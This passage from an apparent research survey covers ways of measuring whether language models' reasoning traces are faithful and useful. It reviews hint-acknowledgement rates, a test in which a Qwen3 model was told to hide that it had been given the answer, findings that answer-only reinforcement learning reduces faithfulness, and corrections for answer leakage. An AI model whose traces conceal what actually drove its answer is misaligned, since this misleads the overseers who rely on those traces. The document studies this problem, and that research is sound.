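Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the trace and $a$ the answer. If the trace makes no difference, the KL divergence is zero.

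They tested the measures on cases where two models had changed their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score as more faithful. The KL measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek higher, while a gradient-based alternative ranked Qwen higher. The alternative measures how strongly the answer reacts to tiny changes in each token's internal representation, and takes the trace's share of the total.

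This is weak evidence for the gradient measure, because two models can be ranked in only two ways. Acknowledging a hint is also a questionable standard for comparison, because a model that discloses more doesn't necessarily depend more on its trace.

Another measure also covers the connections between steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a strong language model identify the earlier steps that each step logically follows from. They then measure how much the writer's prediction of a step depends on those supporting steps ($D_2$) and how much on other parts of the trace ($D_1$). Added up over the whole trace, these give

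$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

The second dimension is inefficiency, the share of all this dependence that goes to steps that don't lead to the answer.

To test the faithfulness score, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model an answer and told it to hide that it had received one. On maths problems, unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% at the answer step but did not rise across the whole trace. When they secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning instead, unfaithfulness across the whole trace rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

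Both $D_1$ and $D_2$ condition on the question and measure only dependence on earlier steps. A model that answers directly from the question and ignores its trace therefore adds almost nothing to either. Liu and colleagues' score is useful for finding undisclosed connections within a trace, but it doesn't measure how much the answer depends directly on the question.

### What training for correct answers does

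Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the model earns the same reward whether or not its answer depends on the trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that Han and colleagues (2026) found such training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty's one-sentence summary doesn't say how faithfulness was measured, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

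*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also changed the hint's value in its hinted arithmetic experiment, either in the question or in the trace. As ordinary training went on, changing the hint in the question came to affect the answer more than changing it in the trace. This did not happen when only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the weight updates.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own correct solutions. Unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8% on one set of maths problems, but stayed at about 22% on a harder set. Adding a faithfulness term to the training objective reduced the 19.8% only to 19.7%. Also removing steps that didn't lead to the answer reduced it to 18.3%.

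*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also reports that training for accuracy can reduce faithfulness in models that process images as well as text. However, it counts a trace as faithful if it is correct and consistent with the answer, even if the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes rewarding the answer's dependence on the trace as well as its correctness. The two goals can conflict. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with equal rewards for correctness and faithfulness. The model could improve on either when trained for it alone, but with both rewards, faithfulness rose more slowly and correctness stalled.

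Basu and Chakraborty's own results seem to contradict all this. They removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models. On school maths problems, this changed the answer in 87.5% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini and more than 90% for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their traces.

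But Basu and Chakraborty compared different models, not the same model before and after training. They also guessed how to classify some of the models. xAI has not said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and they classed it as lacking such training because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument partly circular. Their comparison can't outweigh experiments that follow one model through training.

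### Measures that disagree

Some of the conflict comes from how the studies measure dependence. On school maths problems, deleting a sentence nearly always changed the answers of the R1 models that Basu and Chakraborty tested. Jia and Mu planted mistakes in the traces of a smaller R1 model on the same kind of problem, and only 5.1% of runs ended in a wrong answer. Their model had a chance to recover because it could keep writing after the mistake, which probably explains much of the gap.

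Removing one sentence can also affect the answer far less than removing the whole trace. The model Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the maths problems with a trace and 2% without one, so it needed to write something. Yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. If several sentences contain the same information, none of them is necessary alone. Low scores on single-sentence tests may therefore reflect repetition as much as unused reasoning.

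Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model to improve on one faithfulness measure also improves it on others. They sampled several traces per question from three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored the traces with one measure, and trained each model on its best-scoring trace for each question. In some runs, they also trained the model to prefer that trace to the worst-scoring one. They then evaluated the trained models with the other measures.

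For the four edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced, training for one measure improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the measures were unrelated, about 36 would improve by chance. The measures seem to have something in common, but a developer who trains for one can't rely on the others improving.

The planted-mistake and paraphrasing tests were the hardest to reconcile. Training for sensitivity to mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the trace changes, and on the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer. An ideal model would respond to meaning and ignore wording, but these models may have become more sensitive to any edit.

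A measure that leaves the text unchanged gave better results. It involves training the model to forget the knowledge behind one step, then checking whether the answer changes. Optimizing for this measure also improved scores on the text-based measures in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The method suits steps that state facts. Sun and colleagues did not apply it to maths traces because erasing a number or an operator could also disrupt the model's work on unrelated problems.

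## How much a trace raises a reader's probability of the answer

Editing a trace shows how much the writer's answer depends on it. To find out whether the trace is any use to another model, a researcher can give it to a reader and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. Let $q$ be the question, $t$ the trace and $a$ the correct answer, and let $p$ stand for the probabilities of one fixed reader. The likelihood gain is

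$$G = \log p(a \mid q, t) - \log p(a \mid q).$$

The gain is zero if the trace doesn't change the probability of the answer, 0.69 nats if the trace doubles it, and negative if the trace lowers it.

Suppose a reader sees only the question in the pen example, has to answer at once, and gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.20. The probabilities below are invented too.

| Trace | Content | Probability of 12 | Gain (nats) |
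|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straightforward working | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| B | The answer, stated twice | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| C | Correct but unusual working | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| D | Working with a wrong price per pen | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Trace B scores highest even though it contains no working. All four traces end with the answer, so the reader can copy it from any of them, and the error in D lowers its score by only 0.17 nats compared with A. The scores are also close together because no trace can score more than −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats, at which point the reader would be certain of the answer.

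Real data show the same pattern. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored explanations of the answers to true-or-false questions. Lists of relevant facts written by humans gained an average of 0.121 nats. Statements that combined the question and answer gained 0.505, and sentences that only gave the answer gained 0.673. A reader that starts at even odds can't gain more than 0.693, so 0.673 is close to the maximum. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate reader on each kind of explanation, so each reader could learn where to find the answer.

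The plain gain did better on explanations from four language models. It ranked the models in the same order as human judges did, from GPT-4 at 0.501 to Flan-T5 at 0.102. Some of these explanations may also have revealed the answer, but the ranking suggests that the gain can also reflect differences in quality.

### Choices that change the score

Older measures compare the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation. If the reader's top answer is wrong without a trace and 12 with any of the four traces, all four get the same accuracy score. Log-probabilities also measure changes that leave the top answer the same.

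The choice of reader also affects how well a low gain identifies unhelpful sentences. In *ReCEval*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) added repetitive or irrelevant sentences to reasoning about science questions and tested whether a low gain would reveal them. They measured success with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. With GPT-2 XL as the reader, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.60, depending on the kind of sentence. Fine-tuning the same model on reasoning of this type raised it to between 0.65 and 0.67. The larger LLaMA-7B reached 0.68 to 0.70 without fine-tuning.

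The baseline can be something other than the bare question. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares an explanation with a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Trace B would show almost no gain over a baseline like that. The gain also depends on whether the reader has to answer at once. A reader that may write its own working first might reach 12 nearly every time, so no trace could raise the probability much.

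When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined into one score. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this for training rewards: adding up the log-probabilities, dividing that sum by the number of tokens, or averaging the plain probabilities.

Suppose the answer, "The price of the 18 pens is 12 pounds.", has ten tokens, including the full stop. After one trace, the reader gives "12" a probability of only 0.01 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. After another trace, it gives each of the ten tokens 0.85. The average probability is higher after the first trace (0.89 against 0.85), even though the reader is very unlikely to get the price right. The probability of the whole sentence is much lower after the first trace (0.009 against 0.20) because of the low probability of "12".

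Averaging the log-probabilities puts these two traces in the right order, because dividing both sums by ten can't change which is larger. But it distorts comparisons between questions, because the same help from a trace looks smaller when the answer is longer. If a trace raises only the probability of the "12" from 0.20 to 0.95, the summed gain is 1.56 whether the expected answer is the full sentence or just "12", but the average gain is 0.16 for the sentence and 1.56 for "12" alone.

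Averaging over a set of questions requires a similar choice. Suppose one question has a one-token answer with a gain of 1.56 nats per token, and another has a 99-token answer with a gain of zero. The average is 0.78 nats per token if each answer counts equally, but 0.016 if each token does.

Finally, one can score either the correct answer or the writer's own. If trace D had ended with 27 pounds, it would probably have lowered the reader's probability of 12 and raised the probability of 27. Prasad and colleagues score the writer's own answer to measure how well the reasoning supports its conclusion. Chen and colleagues point out that an explanation of a wrong answer can then get a positive score. To measure whether a trace helps a reader get the question right, one has to score the correct answer.

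### Information that a limited reader can use

It is tempting to describe the gain as the amount of information that the trace contains about the answer. In the standard theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the entropy of $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

But the pen question already determines its answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero, and no trace can reduce it. By this definition, no trace for a well-posed maths problem adds any information about the answer beyond what the question gives.

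The definition gives this result because it puts no limit on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted coded messages. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else until somebody breaks the code.

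Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of models, $\mathcal{V}$, which could be all the models that one can get by fine-tuning a particular network. They define the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy as the lowest average surprise that any model in the class can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the model $f$ assigns to $Y$ given $X$. The V-information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is how much lower this entropy is than it would be if the models received no input. If the class contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon mutual information.

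For a trace, the models read the question in both cases. Writing $Q$, $T$ and $A$ for the question, trace and answer, the information that the trace adds is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to A \mid Q) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Q) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Q, T).$$

A trace can greatly raise a reader's probability of the answer even when the question determines the answer. If the question asks for the two prime factors of a 200-digit number, a trace that states one of them leaves only a division, which a computer can do in an instant. Without the trace, finding the factors might take the computer longer than anyone could wait. Processing a text can increase its V-information about something else, although it can never increase its Shannon information. A trace is usable because it contains the results of work that the reader would otherwise have to do.

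V-information is an average over many examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a pointwise version for single examples. With the question as the baseline, as Chen and colleagues' framework allows, the pointwise V-information of a trace is

$$\log g'[q, t](a) - \log g[q](a).$$

This has the same form as the likelihood gain, but it uses two models. Here $g$ is the model in the class that best predicts answers from questions alone, and $g'$ is the one that best predicts them from questions and traces. In practice, researchers fine-tune one model for each task and test both on held-out examples.

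A fixed reader avoids the two rounds of training, but its average gain over a set of questions can be negative because it may be unable to ignore a confusing trace. V-information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that a model in the class can always ignore its input. For a single example, either score can be negative.

Fine-tuning has the opposite drawback. Once a reader has trained on many solutions that use false position, trace C will no longer be unusual to it. The trace's score then measures how useful such traces are to a reader that knows the method, and is weaker evidence of how useful they are to one that doesn't.

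In either case, the score belongs to a trace and a reader together. Suppose three readers receive trace A:

| Reader | Probability without the trace | Probability with it | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

A trace may raise the reader's probability of the answer only slightly, either because a weak reader can't follow it or because a strong reader hardly needs it. Reporting the probabilities with and without the trace, as well as the gain, helps distinguish the two cases.

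How much readers agree seems to depend on the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared different models' pointwise scores on the same examples. The correlation between models was above 0.80 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but between 0.40 and 0.65 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. These scores were for ordinary inputs, not traces, but a researcher who uses a single reader should expect some of the result to be specific to that reader.

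### Scoring a trace step by step

A single score for the whole trace doesn't show where the help comes from. To find out, one can cut the trace after each step and score the answer every time. If $t_{\le k}$ is the trace up to and including step $k$, the gain from that step is

$$\Delta_k = \log p(a \mid q, t_{\le k}) - \log p(a \mid q, t_{\le k-1}).$$

The gains of the steps add up to the gain of the whole trace. For the pen problem, the reader's probabilities might change as follows, with each sentence as one step.

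| Trace | Probability of 12, from no trace to the full trace | Gain of each sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.50, 0.55, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.10, 0.55 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.00, 1.57, 0.01 |
| C | 0.20, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 | −1.39, 0.69, 1.79, 0.41 |
| D | 0.20, 0.05, 0.80 | −1.39, 2.77 |

The curves differ much more than the totals. All of trace B's gain comes from the sentence that states the answer. In trace D, the wrong price per pen lowers the probability of 12, presumably because 27 now looks more likely. The next sentence then raises the probability of 12 by more than it fell.

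For questions with a fixed set of options, *STEP* (2026) describes how a researcher can reuse the trace the model has already written, so each step needs only one forward pass.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) calls the probabilities of all the possible answers after each prefix of the trace an answer-distribution trajectory. The trajectory gives both the probability of the correct answer and the model's overall uncertainty. *Think or Not?* (2025) measures both for each step. A step can make the model more certain while making the correct answer less probable. For example, if the correct answer is 12, this happens when a step raises the probability of 27 from 0.30 to 0.90 and lowers that of 12 from 0.20 to 0.05.

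In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write traces and, for each trace, correlated the model's uncertainty about the answer with the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that as the model becomes more certain, the correct answer tends to become more probable. On school maths problems, the average correlation for Gemma-2-9B was −0.30 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 0.64 afterwards. The correlation rose for all six models with both untuned and tuned versions, though two Qwen models already had strong positive correlations without the tuning.

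On harder algebra problems, the correlation between certainty and the probability of the correct answer was −0.77 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.80 on school maths. The model tended to become more certain as the correct answer became less probable. Its certainty is therefore not a reliable measure of progress when the correct answer is unknown, especially on problems that are too hard for it.

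### Using the gain to find mistakes

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use the gain from each step to find where reasoning goes wrong. They assume that every correct step adds information about the correct answer. Under their assumptions, if a step needs a skill that the model writing the trace lacks, neither that step nor any later one adds such information.

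One method estimates the gain from each reasoning step by fine-tuning a separate model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from the reasoning so far. It then compares the average log-probability the supervisor gives the correct answer before and after the step. This method doesn't require labeling each step as right or wrong, but it does require the correct final answers to train the supervisor.

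In one experiment, Ton and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B two random numbers below 100,000, $x$ and $y$, and had it calculate $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x + 2y$. They compared their method with a classifier that reads the same text and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

| | $3x$ | $2y$ | $3x + 2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's accuracy | 80% | 98% | 42% |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
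| Classifier's average prediction | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The gain was lowest at the addition step, where Llama made most of its mistakes. Llama mainly failed when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could predict a failure from the question alone, and its prediction never changed.

However, Llama got the addition right 42% of the time, and the step then contained the correct answer. The supervisor still gained almost nothing on average. It was a fine-tuned version of the same model, so it may already have been able to do the sums that Llama got right. If so, the low gain partly reflects what the supervisor could do without the step.

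The method worked less well on single steps than on averages. In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote solutions to school maths problems in which every multiplication was wrong. Multiplication steps gained an average of 0.026 nats, while addition, division and subtraction steps each gained about 1. But when Ton and colleagues used the gain to classify individual steps, they classified only 72% correctly and flagged 62% of correct steps as mistakes.

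They also tested solutions to harder problems, where human annotators had labelled each step. The average gain was 0.168 nats for correct steps, −0.011 for neutral ones and 0.058 for wrong ones. Wrong steps therefore gained more than neutral ones, although the theory predicts that they should add nothing. A wrong step can still contain useful information. For example, the first sentence of trace D might suggest to the reader that it should work out a price per pen. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, classifying steps by their gain was correct 74% of the time.

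### The potential of an unfinished trace

The step scores so far make the reader answer immediately. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, instead let the writer continue from each prefix in its own way. They define the potential of a prefix as the probability that the writer goes on to reach the correct answer:

$$\text{pot}(t_{\le k}) = P(\text{final answer} = a \mid q, t_{\le k}).$$

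The probability that a partial trace will lead to the correct answer cannot be computed in a single forward pass, because it depends on every way the trace might continue. Bachmann and colleagues estimate it by sampling 128 continuations from each prefix and counting how many end in the correct answer. By their formula, measuring one trace at 20 points requires generating about as much text as 1,280 complete traces.

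A step can raise the immediate score without changing the potential. Suppose a writer has worked out that 18 pens make 6 packs at 2 pounds each, and always multiplies 6 by 2 correctly when it writes out the calculation. The potential is already 1, so writing that step doesn't change it. But if a reader must answer at once, the step might raise its probability of the correct answer from 0.55 to 0.95. In general, a step raises the potential if it gets the writer past something it often gets wrong, and the immediate score if it contains a result the reader couldn't supply itself.

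Bachmann and colleagues split each trace for 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination into 20 pieces. They kept only traces that ended in the correct answer, and only problems that the model didn't always solve. The table gives the share of these traces with each feature.

| Model | Rise of over 40 points in one piece | Below 5% until just before the end | Fall of at least 30 points | No fall of over 10 points in one piece |
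|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

The researchers call the sharp rises "insights" and the large falls "tangents". They conclude that much of the difficulty lies in a few key steps, and that reasoning models (the two Qwen3 models here) produce tangents more often. The second conclusion doesn't fit this table very well, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many tangents as Qwen3-32B, but it does hold on an easier set of maths problems.

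The last column probably makes the traces look more erratic than they are, because an estimate from 128 samples is noisy. Even if the true potential stayed at 50% throughout, about one step in 18 would appear to fall by more than 10 points, or roughly one false fall per trace. Chance falls of 30 points are much rarer, so the evidence for the tangents is stronger.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found a similar mixture in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In successful traces, the chance of success usually rose in several stages, with some drops. Most changes were small, and a few were large.

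Bachmann and colleagues also prove that the average potential of successful traces never falls from one token to the next. This results from selecting only the successes, because the expected change at every step is zero over all traces. Suppose a trace has a potential of 50%, and the model is equally likely to take a step that raises it to 80% or one that lowers it to 20%. The average over all continuations stays at 50%. But 80% of the continuations that end correctly took the better step, so their average potential rises to 68%. A rising average among correct traces is therefore not evidence that the model reasons well.

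### What a flat or falling step shows

A step that leaves the potential unchanged may be one the writer can reliably produce. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the writer never gets wrong but still has to carry out. Deleting every step that leaves the potential unchanged could therefore remove work needed to reach the answer.

Models and humans also don't always find the same steps hard. In one problem, a woman walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop. A Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for her speed, which raised the potential only a little. Most of the increase came when it put the speed back into an equation to find the time in the coffee shop, which most people would find easier. In another trace, the potential jumped at the word "corresponding", probably because that word led the model to give concrete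 values when it might otherwise have continued with unnecessary calculations.

A long flat stretch can also mean that the reasoning contributes nothing. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace whose potential hardly rose until it gave the correct answer, 80, at the very end. Nothing in the trace led to that number, and the model wrote that it was guessing. Checking only the final answer would have missed this, because the answer was correct.

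With the immediate score, a step with no gain may be repetitive or irrelevant, or it may prepare for a later step. Prasad and colleagues found that 72.7% of human-written chains of reasoning had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of chains with an added repetitive or irrelevant sentence. When they added up the gains of every two consecutive steps, the share of human-written chains with only positive gains rose to 87.7%, so some steps evidently help only in combination with their neighbours.

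Falls in potential are ambiguous too, because a step can lower the model's chances of solving the problem without being false. In one trace that Bachmann and colleagues examined, the model tried a well-known inequality to find a minimum. The inequality was valid but gave too low a bound for this problem, and the potential dropped sharply. The model later found a better approach and solved the problem.

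Scoring the writer's own answer also doesn't show whether a step is right. Bachmann and colleagues counted how often continuations from a prefix reach the same answer as the original trace, and found that models can settle on a wrong answer very early. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones when a model rewrites the rest of its trace. The two results are compatible because correct answers can reappear more often across many traces even if some wrong answers also keep reappearing.

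In the pen example, the opening sentences of traces C and D each lower the probability of 12 from 0.20 to 0.05. C's sentence is a valid start to an unfamiliar method, but D's contains a mistake. Someone has to check the arithmetic to tell them apart.

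## Traces that give the answer away

Answer leakage occurs when a trace contains the answer, or a paraphrase of it, that the reader can copy. This alone can raise the reader's probability of the answer. The four pen traces have nearly equal likelihood gains because once the reader can copy the answer, the rest of the trace hardly affects the score.

### Three ways to contain the answer

Jiang and colleagues built explanations that leak the answer in different ways for StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses.

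A verbatim leak only states the answer, as in "The answer is True." A paraphrase, which researchers call a vacuous rationale, turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." It is harder to detect automatically because the word "True" doesn't appear. In trace B of the pen example, the sentence "The price of 18 pens is 12 pounds" is a vacuous rationale.

An explanation can also give the three facts and then add "The answer is True." This leaks as much as the bare answer, but it is a real explanation that ends by stating its result, as trace A does. Most good explanations have this form. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on one set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a set of logical judgements. They treat leakage as something a measure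 has to control for, not as a fault in the explanation.

Under a good correction, the three facts should therefore score about the same with or without the final sentence, and both versions should score well above the bare answer and the vacuous rationale.

### Why deleting the answer is not enough

One remedy is to delete every mention of the answer before the reader sees the trace. This works for trace B, which then contains nothing useful, but it can also delete numbers that the working needs. If each pack of pens cost 1 pound, the answer would be 6, and deleting every 6 from trace A would also remove the number of packs.

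Deletion can also leave clues. English puts a negation after an auxiliary verb, so "the pack [blank] cost 2 pounds" suggests a missing "does not". The positive sentence would have "costs". In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models learned to exploit such gaps.

Even the form of a sentence can reveal the answer. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) studies a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Explanations of the form "A is a B" usually appear when the hypothesis follows, and "A is not a B" when it contradicts the premise, so a reader can often guess the answer from the grammar.

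Sia and colleagues avoid the problem by using the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis and then testing the original model on the new version, so no reader sees the explanation. If the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl". If the explanation is faithful, the model should give the answer it implies. The test doesn't measure whether the explanation is usable, and Jiang and colleagues point out that most explanations are too complex to convert into logic in this way.

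The effect of deleting the stated answer depends on the task. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed the sentences that declare the answer, roughly 3% to 11% of the words, and the reader's accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell gradually as the researchers cut more from the end, so the useful content was spread through the text. But in *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when readers had to answer competition maths problems at once, 94.5% of their first successes came only after the trace had stated the answer.

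### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

Hase and colleagues wanted to know how well an explanation helps an observer predict the writer's output, whether or not that output is correct. The observer, or simulator, is a fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model. For each example, it predicts the output from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both. They class an explanation as leaking if the simulator correctly predicts the writer's output from the explanation alone.

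Let $d_i$ be 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction for example $i$ into a right one, −1 if it turns a right one into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. With $n_0$ non-leaking and $n_1$ leaking explanations, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{non-leaking}} d_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} d_i\right).$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The leaking ones raise the simulator's accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the other ten lower it by 10. The average change across all 100 is a rise of 35 points, but LAS is 15 because it weights the two groups equally.

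The adjustment made a large difference for one model that Hase and colleagues tested on logical judgements. The model wrote its explanations without seeing its own answers. With these explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the model's outputs correctly, but the model's LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. Human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 points on the same task.

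If every explanation leaks, $n_0$ is zero and LAS is undefined. If only a few don't leak, they still determine half of the score, which makes it noisy. The leakage test also flags good explanations. The first two sentences of trace A don't state the price, but a reader could probably work out 12 from them without seeing the question, so the test would count them as a leak.

The test also misses some leaks. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role for 600 examples and could predict the output from the explanation alone in 428 of them. The simulator had failed to do so in 87 of those 428.

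Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that leak less. The training objective rewards a high probability of the output when the simulator sees both question and explanation, and penalises a high probability when it sees only the explanation:

$$\alpha \log p(y \mid q, t) - (1-\alpha) \log p(y \mid t).$$

Here $y$ is the writer's output and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For one model, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of the four LAS changes tested with this method was statistically significant.

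### Comparing with a vacuous rationale

Chen and colleagues put the leak into the baseline instead. Their measure, REV, is the pointwise V-information of the explanation $t$ with a vacuous rationale $b$ as the baseline:

$$\text{REV} = \log g'[b, t](a) - \log g[b](a).$$

One fine-tuned reader, $g'$, sees both texts, and the other, $g$, sees only the vacuous rationale.

Chen and colleagues tested this on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options each. LAS gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones. REV also ranked four kinds of human and model explanations in the same order as human raters did, but LAS swapped two of them.

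The measure doesn't work if the reader can easily extract the answer from the vacuous rationale used as the baseline. Suppose a reader that sees "18 pens cost 12 pounds" gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.97. Even a perfect explanation can then raise the answer's log-probability by at most −log 0.97, or 0.03 nats, so good and useless explanations score almost the same.

This makes low REV scores hard to interpret. Human explanations of logical judgements scored 0.075, compared with 0.794 for those in ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B", but a baseline that already reveals the answer would also lower the score.

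REV also omits the original question from both readers' input, so an explanation that only restates the question can look informative. Jiang and colleagues report a score of 0.436 for such restatements, higher than any REV score in their main results. They argue that a person judging an explanation would normally know the question but would not have a sentence that already combines the question with the answer.

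### Training a reader to ignore leaks

Jiang and colleagues keep the question as the baseline and train the reader not to use leaked words. Their method, RORA, has three steps.

They first train a very small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. A model this small can hardly reason, so if it predicts well, it is probably relying on shortcuts. They then use a gradient-based method to estimate each word's average contribution to the predictions over the whole dataset, and flag the words above a threshold.

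Next, a second model rewrites the flagged parts to fit each possible answer. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", but the correct answer in the training data stays True. Most other parts of the explanation stay the same because the rewriting model can usually infer them from the context.

Finally, they train the reader on all versions of the data at once. If $L_e$ is the reader's prediction error on version $e$, training minimises

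$$\sum_e \Big( L_e + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_w L_e(w) \big\|^2_{w=1} \Big).$$

The second term is a penalty based on a hypothetical multiplier $w$ on the reader's output. It is zero if changing $w$ slightly from 1 wouldn't reduce the error on that version. A reader that relied on the word "True" would do well on one version and badly on another, so the same multiplier would be unlikely to suit both. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

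The false leaks are essential for teaching the reader to ignore leaks. If the researchers had only blanked out the leaked words, the reader's best strategy would have been to copy the answer where it was visible and reason where it wasn't, which would have satisfied the penalty.

The final score is the ordinary likelihood gain, but computed with two readers. This specially trained reader gives the probability with the explanation, and a second reader, trained on questions alone, gives the probability without it. Both read the original data.

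### How the corrections compare

Jiang and colleagues applied all three corrections to StrategyQA. The table also gives the uncorrected likelihood gain and the plain gain in accuracy. The human ratings run from −1, for an explanation that doesn't support the answer, to 3, for one that adds enough information beyond the question and answer.

| Explanation | Uncorrected gain | RORA | REV | LAS | Accuracy gain | Human rating |
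|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 | – |
| Same facts, then the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 | – |
| Answer only | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
| By GPT-4 | 0.501 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
| By GPT-3.5 | 0.412 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
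| By Llama 2 7B | 0.155 | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
| By Flan-T5 Large | 0.102 | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

RORA reverses the ranking of the human-written facts and the bare answer. The facts now score three times as high as the bare answer, and adding the answer to them barely changes their score. RORA is the only measure in the table that ranks both versions of the facts above both kinds of empty explanation.

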